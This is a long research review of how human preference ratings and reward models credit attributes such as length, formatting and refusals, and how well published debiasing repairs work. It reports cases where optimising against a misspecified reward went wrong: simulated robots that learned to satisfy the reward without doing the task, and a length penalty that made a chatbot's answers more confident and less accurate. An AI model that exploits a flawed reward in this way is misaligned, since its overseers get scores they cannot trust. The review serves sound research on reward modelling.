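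The two results are consistent if the extra words usually make useful points in ordinary data but are padding in the experiment. Suppose each useful point adds 0.4 to a response's score and each hundred extra words subtracts 0.2. A response that uses 200 extra words to make two useful points gains 0.4 overall and wins 60% of comparisons. A response with 200 words of padding loses 0.4 and wins 40%. These invented values reproduce both the 60% from ordinary data and the roughly 39% implied for individual raters in the experiment. Length has a positive weight in the ordinary data and a negative effect in the experiment, even though the raters have the same tastes. Controlling for accuracy doesn't remove the difference, because two equally accurate answers can differ in how much they cover.

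AI judges show the same distinction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests judges on two kinds of pairs. In one, the longer response elaborates on the shorter without adding facts. In the other, the shorter response is a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version in the first kind but chose the full answer in 96% of the second. Three other judges preferred the longer version in both. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question met more of the marking criteria and got higher scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But models that wrote about 520 characters per answer scored no better on average than models that wrote about 230, and the difference in length between models was mostly a matter of style.

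For reward models, the 60.1% that Bharadwaj and colleagues report is compatible with RATE's small effects of length. Their figure is how often the longer version scores higher, however narrowly, whereas RATE averages the size of the difference. A reward model that adds a tiny amount for length in most pairs would have a high rate and a small average effect. The effect of length also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several with maths solutions and much wordier rewrites. One from AllenAI picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. For a DeBERTa model, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%.

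### What rewriting can't isolate

Length is hard to isolate because adding words also adds content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates a longer response by expanding a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging, 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol, and says that people "may experience" the benefits. It therefore has more words, facts, jargon and hedging, and raters who reject it may dislike any of these. The paper's example for vagueness also changes the format, since the vague version is a list of labelled headings and the specific one is prose.

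Double rewriting can't remove such changes when they appear and disappear with the attribute. In one example from Reber and colleagues, an answer describes what a criminal justice degree is able to do for a student. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making the sentiment positive again raised the score to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole difference to sentiment, but the negative version is also false. For a factual statement, sentiment and accuracy may be impossible to vary separately.

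Some attributes don't apply to every text. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases and use only datasets where the attribute makes sense. Refusals are a different problem, because a refusal rewritten as a helpful answer has almost nothing in common with the original.

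The instruction also determines which attribute the experiment measures. "More helpful" could mean more information, a clearer explanation or a friendlier tone. Reber and colleagues point out that adding "providing additional relevant information or clarification" makes the request more precise, but it also makes the experiment largely about added information. Two researchers who both report the effect of helpfulness may therefore have measured different things. Instructions can also be wrong. The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy, presumably because of a copying mistake in the appendix.

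Rewritten texts may also be unlike the responses users normally see. GPT-4o has rewritten both versions in a RATE pair, once or twice, so they share its style, and people or reward models may respond differently to the same change in a rougher text. Applying the results to natural responses therefore relies again on the additivity assumption, which a researcher could test by having people edit a sample of natural responses.

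Finally, the human samples are small. The 33.7% for length is consistent with 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority, which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%. That is enough to conclude that most raters rejected these longer versions, but they may have mildly liked or mildly disliked sycophancy, which was at around 50%. The reported agreement rates also imply that all three raters chose the same response in only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% for vagueness, where the three judges were the researchers. In the lawyers' experiment, the drop of 26.7 points has a wide interval, from 11 to 41 points, because all 300 judgements came from 12 people.

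## Do the estimated weights match what raters say they value?

Asking raters what they care about, and seeing whether their judgements match their answers, is a cheaper way to check a weight than making counterfactual pairs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen et al., October 2026) did this with PRISM, whose 1,396 participants stated their priorities before they talked to any model. They marked on a slider from 0 to 100 how important it was that a language model "produces factual and informative responses", and did the same for six other attributes. Each participant then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

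Sliders don't force trade-offs. Helpfulness and factuality both averaged close to 90, and 33 participants gave all seven attributes the same score. Chen and colleagues therefore use relative priorities, meaning how far each attribute's score is above or below the participant's own average.

### What the ratings reward

The regression has the form

rating = α(conversation) + β₁ · x₁ + … + β₁₂ · x₁₂ + μ(model) + π(position) + error.

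The constant α differs for each conversation and absorbs everything its responses share, including the prompt and the participant's habit of rating high or low, just as subtracting B from A does in the basic regression. The term μ absorbs how well each model usually does, and π absorbs the position on the screen. Controlling for the model removes one source of confounding that was a worry in Arena, where stronger models may also format more. It doesn't remove confounding from attributes that vary between answers by the same model.

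The x terms are twelve features computed from the text. Seven are proxies for the surveyed attributes, and five measure things the survey didn't cover, such as length and refusal language. Length has the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length is associated with 5.56 extra rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusal language. Phrases that express caution have almost zero weight.

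Model and position alone explain 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raises this to 22.6%, adding the other five features instead raises it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raises it to 25.6%. Some of the remaining three quarters or so is surely noise, but omitted attributes could explain much of it.

The weight on length was also estimated from unusually short answers. According to *PRISM-X*, the dataset's builders told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median response has 57. About 13% of responses stop mid-sentence because they reached a length limit. Extra words at this length often complete an answer, so the 5.56 points are weak evidence of whether people prefer 600-word answers to 300-word ones.

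The weights also depend on the prompt. The weight on length rises by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Compared with unguided conversations, in conversations about controversial topics the weight on length is 1.68 points higher, the penalty for refusal language is 1.18 points smaller, and the weight on relevance is 1.43 points lower.

### Stated priorities match perceptions, not text proxies

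To test whether people reward what they say they value, Chen and colleagues let each weight depend on the participant's stated priority:

weight of participant i on attribute k = β_k + γ_k · priority of i for k.

If γ is positive, people who care more about an attribute also reward it more. The answer depends on how the researchers measure the attribute, and they tried three ways:

- A *text proxy* is a single feature chosen to match the survey's wording. For "factual and informative", it is how many numbers and capitalised words there are per 100 words.
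- A *composite* combines all twelve features, weighted by how well they predict participants' own judgements of the attribute. Participants gave these judgements after each conversation, about the answer they had rated highest.
- A *model profile* is the average of other participants' judgements of the model that wrote the answer.

With all three in one regression, the average γ is 0.00 (standard error 0.09) for text proxies, 0.33 (0.14) for composites and 0.85 (0.23) for model profiles. The table gives the proxies and profiles for each attribute. Its third column shows how strongly each proxy is associated with participants' perception of the attribute, on a standardised scale.

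| Attribute | Text proxy | Proxy's association with perception | γ, text proxy | γ, model profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Well written and coherent | Few defects, such as cut-off sentences | 0.09 | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases such as "others argue" | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safe | Phrases expressing caution | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
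| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Creative and inspiring | Varied vocabulary | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

People who prioritised factual answers gave relatively high ratings to models that others found factual, but they didn't reward answers with more numbers and names. Ratings do match raters' profiles, but the effect is small compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation.

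The profiles could just measure general quality, since a model that people find factual is usually one they find helpful too. Across the 21 models, the seven profiles have an average correlation of 0.92. Chen and colleagues removed what the profiles have in common, and the average γ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly positive. They also paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, which gave an average γ of −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing when profiles are the only measure.

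These checks make general quality an unlikely explanation for the whole result, but the profiles still describe only 21 models. A model with a reputation for safety may also have a particular tone, and people who prioritise safety may like that tone. The μ terms don't correct for this, because they absorb only how much people like a model on average, not which people like it.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor measures?

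The zero for text proxies could mean that people don't know what they reward, or that the proxies don't measure the attributes. The third column of the table favours the second explanation, because length is more strongly associated with perceived factuality (0.09) than the factuality proxy is (0.01). Capital letters are a poor measure of the factuality people ask for, and an unreliable measure pulls γ towards zero, as it does an ordinary weight.

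The evidence is mixed, though. The proxies for coherence and viewpoints follow perceptions best, yet their γ values are slightly negative. Their standard errors are about 0.3, so the values could also be moderately positive. If measurement is the problem, the composites should do better than the proxies. They seem to, but their differences from the proxies and from the profiles are not statistically significant. The composites also predict perceptions poorly in new data, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12.

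Self-knowledge can be tested more cleanly when people see the attributes of each option listed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, which varied from choice to choice. Participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. In two studies of homes, their reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average. For films, the average correlation was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

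So people can know their own weights fairly well when they can see the attributes. A reader of a chatbot's answer has to work out how factual it is, which is harder. Morris and colleagues also asked after people had made their choices, whereas PRISM asked before. Poor measures are probably the main reason for the zero in PRISM, but the study can't rule out some lack of self-knowledge.

The match with profiles doesn't show that people reward the attribute itself either. Chen and colleagues didn't independently check whether answers were correct, and an authoritative tone can hide errors from readers, as Hosking and colleagues found in their experiment. A rater can sincerely prioritise accuracy and consistently reward answers that seem accurate, yet put little weight on whether those answers are actually accurate.

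### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants could also write open comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used rules to detect comments about length. By these rules, 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer ones at least once.

These requests did predict what people rewarded. Each participant's score was the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the weight on length was 0.78 points lower. The drop was similar, 0.68 points, when the score used only earlier conversations, so the result doesn't depend on comments written after the ratings. Relative priorities for the seven surveyed attributes added no detectable information about the weight on length.

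This is further evidence against a general lack of self-knowledge, because people's comments about a concrete feature agree with how they rate it. However, requests had no detectable association with the weight on length within the same conversation, which is puzzling because one might expect the closest match there.

The detection rules are also rough. An independent coder agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules flagged, but the rules missed around 80% of the requests the coder found. For requests for shorter answers, the check covered only 22 flagged comments. The rules flagged about 7% of 1,396 participants, so most of the flagged comments must have been among those the researchers used to write the rules and then excluded from the check.

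The practical gain is also small. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding a participant's comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model that used no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

### Do written explanations confirm the features?

Movva and colleagues checked their autoencoder features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. The method itself does not use these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the four features were chosen at random from the inactive ones. If chance matches are equally common in both cases, about 41% of explanations match for reasons other than chance ((60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3)).

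Movva and colleagues expected many failures, since explanations are often brief and people struggle to describe their reasoning. The result is good evidence that the features correspond to differences people notice, but much weaker evidence about the weights. An annotator who justifies a choice by mentioning any obvious difference between the responses will produce a match, even if that difference had no influence on the choice. A more informative check would test whether explanations mention features with large weights more often than equally visible features with weights near zero.

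People can also explain choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses and then justify each choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus and, after a swap, praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

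The participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, particularly if both were mediocre. Some of their justifications still fitted the original choice, and others were too vague to fit either. The experiment shows that a plausible explanation isn't proof of what caused the choice, but it doesn't show that the participants had no preference.

PRISM's more structured questions have a similar limitation. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants judged the top-rated answer on its own, then said how much each attribute mattered in choosing it over the others. Chen and colleagues found that the stated reasons closely followed the judgements of the top-rated answer (standardised association 0.55) but hardly followed measured differences in the text (0.03 for the matching proxy and 0.05 for length). Participants answered both sets of questions at the same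 time, so some of the agreement may come from similar wording or a wish to be consistent.

### Is there a stable valuation to measure?

All these comparisons assume that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test this before combining raters' labels. They borrow the tests from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion about. They distinguish these "non-attitudes" from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and errors such as misreading the task.

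In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of them, or 20%, the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. (They also report an average gap of 23.7 points over all 683 cases. For that to be right, the 136 would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, yet the 44 exact repeats among them differ by 35, so one of the figures may be wrong.)

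Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of those 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference. They selected the 44 for being inconsistent, so these counts don't show that most of PRISM consists of non-attitudes. Participants also rated several answers side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a higher score next to three broken replies than next to three friendlier ones. If a participant rates everything in one conversation higher than in another, the regression's conversation constant absorbs the difference.

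Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. A simpler possibility is that someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency would then select strict raters, whether or not they had thought harder about their ratings.

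They consider the objection that the raters were careless, and reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They also consider the objection that a better noise model would be enough, and reply that a non-attitude should be discarded, while a constructed preference still carries some information. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models.

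Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a valuation is missing, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts some inconsistency even when valuations are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Under the model, a constant difference in score of about 1.4 leads a rater to pick the better-liked response 80% of the time. Two independent judgements would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when the first judgement had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better", which also fits the model. Ten people are too few to exclude other explanations.

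Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions as they chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients had eight attributes, which varied independently in most of the comparisons, so bundling can't explain unstable answers. When a comparison was repeated, people changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Keswani and colleagues take this link as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise, though a model with fixed weights and random noise also predicts that close choices change most.

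Their evidence on the weights is stronger. They fitted a separate model to each session, and two models for the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone wouldn't make agreement fall with time. The correlation between agreement and the time between sessions is only −0.12, so most people's weights probably drifted little over the two weeks. Some participants came to rely more on their most important attribute, which could reflect fatigue or a clearer view of what they wanted.

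Over longer periods, people at least say their preferences are stable. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Given Wu's experiment, this is weak evidence, because participants were agreeing with a text presented as their own. Even within a single task, participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

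Chen and colleagues found that lasting differences between people are largest for length. The weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants, both measured relative to how widely each person's ratings vary. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. But when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02 across the twelve features. In simulations where people's tastes differed as much as estimated, the correlation for length was only 0.04, because three conversations are too few to estimate one person's weight on length.

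## What does a reward model learn from bundled attributes, and can one of them be removed?

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it scores the chosen response above the rejected one in new pairs. They seldom try to recover how much weight people give each attribute. A model can do well on new pairs while rewarding the wrong attributes, because attributes that usually occur together predict the same choices.

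### High accuracy with the wrong division of credit

Suppose raters give instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and the differences in these two attributes have a correlation of 0.9. A reward model that credits truthfulness alone still picks the right response in 89% of pairs. It errs only in conflicts, meaning pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. Conflicts make up just 14% of the pairs, and the reward model gets three quarters of them wrong. If the attributes were uncorrelated, half the pairs would be conflicts and overall accuracy would be 60%, so the developer would notice the problem. (These figures assume raters who never make mistakes and differences that follow a bell curve.)

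Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a similar experiment on real text from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They replaced the dataset's preferences with labels computed from these scores, using weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so they knew how much each attribute contributed to the labels. They drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two attributes. The reward models received only the texts and the labels.

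| Correlation in the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on familiar pairs falls by 1.7 points and accuracy on conflicts by 6.7. Conflicts are harder to begin with, because the two attributes partly cancel out and leave a smaller difference in score. This probably explains the gap of almost five points in the first row, but not why the gap doubles as the correlation rises. The correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a developer who used the dataset unmodified would get results close to those in the third row.

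Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to a shortage of informative data. Only conflicts can show how to divide the credit. If the differences follow a bell curve, conflicts make up a share 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of the pairs, where ρ is the correlation. Out of 15,000 pairs, 7,500 are conflicts at a correlation of 0, but only about 2,150 are at 0.9. With unlimited data, the reward model could still learn the right division. The experiment shows that a reward model can divide credit badly even when its labels follow a simple, fixed rule. Because the labels came from a formula, the experiment is not evidence about what people value.

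### What happens when a model trains on the scores

Training moves a language model towards the responses that the reward model scores highest, and those responses may have one attribute without another that accompanied it in the preference data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a known true reward to label 52,326 pairs of movement sequences, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained a robot on the reward model's scores. For comparison, they trained another robot directly on the true reward.

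| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, trained on its scores | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The signed distance between spoon and mouth therefore predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance did, and the reward model learned the signed distance. This distance keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failing robot higher than the robot trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the scores and not in the training algorithm.

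Higher accuracy didn't even reliably indicate a better reward model. In tests with noisy labels, robots trained with some 99.5% accurate reward models performed worse than robots trained with others that were 98.5% accurate. Omitting attributes also hurt performance. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, the model gave too much weight to bringing the spoon close to the mouth. The robot spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%.

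Chatbots may be less prone to such extreme failures because RLHF penalises them for moving too far from the starting model. But a penalty alone doesn't guarantee this, since Tien and colleagues' robots performed worse when they were penalised for leaving the training data.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for signs of misallocated credit in the internal features of language models. They froze two Gemma models and trained a small add-on that turns sparse-autoencoder features up or down to make preferred responses more likely. They then switched off one category of features at a time and measured how much worse the models fitted the preferences. In the smaller model, switching off the style and formatting features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off the honesty, safety and ethics features raised it only to 2.63.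 In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style and formatting features, and to 2.67 without the honesty, safety and ethics features.

So formatting contributed much more than honesty to the fit on this data. But a reward model, not people, produced the labels, and the add-on could act on only one layer of the network, where formatting may be easier to adjust than honesty. The result isn't evidence that raters value formatting more.

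### Repairing the data

One remedy is to change the labels. Arena's voters penalise refusals by 31 points, often in pairs where the refusal is the safe response to a harmful request. Researchers measured this penalty with autoencoder features, then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained without any swaps scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where random guessing gets 25%. With 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy in other areas, such as maths and instruction-following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

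A score of 8.9% is so far below chance that the reward model must have learned to score unsafe responses above safe ones. The improvement after the swap shows that the pairs identified by the feature contributed to this. It doesn't show that the original labels misrepresented the voters, who may have wanted the unsafe answers. The swap replaced their judgement with the researchers' own, which is reasonable for a developer but doesn't correct the estimate of what voters value. From the swapped labels, the reward model may also have learned to favour other traits of refusals, such as brevity and caution.

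Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs instead. In their rewriting experiment, reward models had disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. To reduce this, they took training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and kept the rewrite labelled as rejected. After further training on these pairs, mixed with some from Arena, disagreement fell to 32.5%. The average score on RewardBench hardly changed.

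Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had favoured structure about as often as people did and sycophancy less often than people did.

The method makes this outcome likely. The researchers call the new pairs counterfactual, but the two responses differ in whatever originally made one better, as well as in the added attribute. No rater judged these pairs. Because the attribute reliably marks the rejected response, training on them lowers its weight whether or not people like it. This helps with jargon, which people disliked in the earlier experiment, but does harm with structure, which they liked. A developer therefore needs to know how raters value an attribute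 before using this repair, and can't learn that from the repair itself.

### Subtracting an attribute from the score

Another approach leaves the data alone and corrects the reward model's scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyse when this works. They define a reward model's reliance on a feature as the feature's coefficient in a regression of the scores on a list of features. The basic repair is then

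repaired score = score − reliance × feature.

Repeating the regression on the same responses with the repaired scores gives a coefficient of exactly zero on that feature and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence that the repair worked.

The length coefficient can differ between sets of responses. Suppose length contributes L − 0.1 · L² to a reward model's score, where L is the length in hundreds of words. Among responses of around 300 words, each extra hundred words adds about 0.4 points, so the repair subtracts 0.4 per hundred words. The repaired score is then neutral about length near 300 words, but each extra hundred words still adds 0.4 points near 100 words and subtracts 0.8 near 700. The repaired score therefore still rewards length if the language model writes much shorter answers than those in the test data, and penalizes length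 if it writes much longer ones.

Reliance also has omitted-attribute bias if the list of features is incomplete. Suppose a reward model has learned the raters' valuations perfectly, with weights of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.2 on length, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who can't measure accuracy estimates the reliance on length as 0.8, as in the earlier example, and subtracts it. The repaired score now has a weight of −0.6 on length, though the repair looks successful because the score has no correlation with length in the data. If the starting model's responses have the same correlation between attributes, the repair reduces the accuracy gain from idealised RLHF at β = 1 from 1.12 standard deviations to 0.64.

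### Four outcomes with the same test scores

Removing one feature can change others even if the list is complete. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case in which the score is a weighted sum of the features and the starting model's responses follow a bell curve. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues is then exact. If length has a weight of a in the score, removing it changes the average of any other feature after training by

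−β × a × Cov(length, feature),

where the covariance is among the starting model's responses.

The table applies the formula to four invented starting models with a = 0.5 and β = 1, assuming that people care about accuracy but not about length or confidence. The changes are in standard deviations, and the outcome names come from Lamparth and colleagues.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
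|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.20 | +0.15 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.20 | −0.15 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer answers are more accurate and less confident. Once the reward for length is removed, the trained model becomes more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to another feature. In this example, though, confidence rises because the reward for length had been holding it down, and it would rise by the same amount whatever weight the reward model gave confidence, even zero.

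Developers usually test reward models on a fixed benchmark whose responses come from other models, so the benchmark would be the same for all four rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that there are four starting models for which the same repair to the same reward model leads to these four outcomes, while every score computed from the fixed test data is identical. These scores include ranking accuracy, win rates and the reliance coefficients. The result holds even if the test data includes each response's true reward, meaning how good the response really is.

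The theorem proves that such starting models exist, not that they are common. It also depends on the test responses coming from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who samples them from the starting model can measure the covariances in the table and predict the outcome. Because idealised RLHF only reweights the starting model's responses by e^(βr), a large enough sample of them, with their features, true rewards and scores before and after the repair, would determine the outcome without any training. Lamparth and colleagues therefore limit their claim to tests that use other responses, which they say is standard for reward-model benchmarks. Sampling from the starting model becomes less reliable as optimisation gets stronger, because the responses that training favours may be too rare to appear in the sample.

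Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the size of the scores, whichever model wrote the responses. RLHF responds to size as well as order, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, even though the ranking stays the same. Subtracting a feature changes the spread of the scores and can widen it. In one of the paper's examples, the removed feature has a weight of 0.5 and correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with two other features, each with a weight of 1. Removing it increases the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41, about 26%.

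The four outcomes also depend on which features count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds nothing to a prediction of the true reward from the prompt and the other listed features. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because a longer answer can be more complete. A shift towards length then doesn't count as substitution, so the classification may miss some cases. If a developer removes length anyway, they also remove part of what raters value, as in the earlier example of thoroughness. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish this from a correction that is merely too large, which subtracting less can fix. Subtracting less generally doesn't help if the feature was worth rewarding.

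### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the experiment on a real chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it with reinforcement learning against a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every hundred tokens. They repeated each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
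| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for telling right from wrong answers by stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the penalty had shortened the answers without side effects. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original chatbot's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

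It is less clear that the reward for length turned into a reward for confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. A length penalty also discourages hedges directly, because they add words. The penalty was a fixed amount, not based on an estimate of how much the reward model relied on length, so it may have been too large. A smaller penalty might have shortened the answers with less damage.

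The length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy. In another of the paper's analyses, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could have favoured sycophancy. The lack of a significant effect fits the point that side effects depend on the starting model and its prompts, so a correlation found in other models' responses is a poor guide.

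### Do published repairs work?

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published repairs on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. The first repair fits a smooth curve relating score to length and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval's prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

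That figure pools the answers to all prompts, but a reward model is only used to compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation after the repair was negative for four of the five reward models, and for three of those it was farther from zero than before. The pooled figure can still be close to zero because some prompts tend to get long, high-scoring answers, which offsets the negative correlation within prompts. The effects on quality varied. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and in one case accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

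The second repair, from *One Bias After Another*, which Fein and Lamparth also co-wrote, finds and removes the direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to an unwanted feature. After this repair, four of the five reward models selected better answers.

A survey of 30 published works on such repairs found none that reports enough evidence to show success by the paper's standard. In five of them, the measure of true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of the five it fell only in the new tests. Another twelve report an improvement after optimisation but don't report what happened to a stated set of other features. The remaining thirteen don't measure true reward after optimisation. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting answers. Many of the twelve repairs may have worked despite the missing evidence, and even a "contaminated success"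 gives people better answers than before.

### Checking a repair by optimising against it

The paper's positive result is that better measurements can separate the outcomes. A developer compares the language model trained on the original scores with the one trained on the repaired scores. The change in average true reward and the changes in the other spurious features always identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same changes. Their practical recommendations are more useful:

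- Optimise against the repaired reward model, using best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, and examine the answers this produces.
- Measure other features of those answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as correctness.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after the repair.
- Use at least two starting models from different families, and estimate reliance from differences between answers to the same prompt.

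These checks take little compute because best-of-N selection requires no training. They would have revealed the problem with the length penalty if the developer had tested open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones. Trying corrections of several sizes would also help distinguish a correction that is too large from one that removes something people want.

No repair leaves every other feature unchanged, so the developer has to decide how large a change matters. When many features are measured, some will change by more than that amount by chance. Average confidence can also stay the same while some answers become more confident and others less. A finding that the other features changed little applies only to those the developer measured, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge.

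The checks also require a measure of true reward that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. TriviaQA has an answer key, so the fall in accuracy was easy to detect. Human raters might have missed it, just as crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed errors in authoritative answers. Such raters could have seen the shorter, more confident answers produced by the length penalty as an improvement.

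## How should preference data be collected and checked so that attributes can be told apart?

Developers who collect new preference data can avoid some of the problems they would otherwise try to fix later, and they can do much of this work before any rater sees a pair.

### What to check before paying for labels

The developer can generate a trial batch of pairs, score every response on the attributes of interest, and measure how often the two responses differ in each attribute and how strongly those differences are correlated. The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method do this even for attributes nobody has listed. Those steps use an autoencoder and name its features without using the raters' choices, so they work on pairs that haven't been rated.

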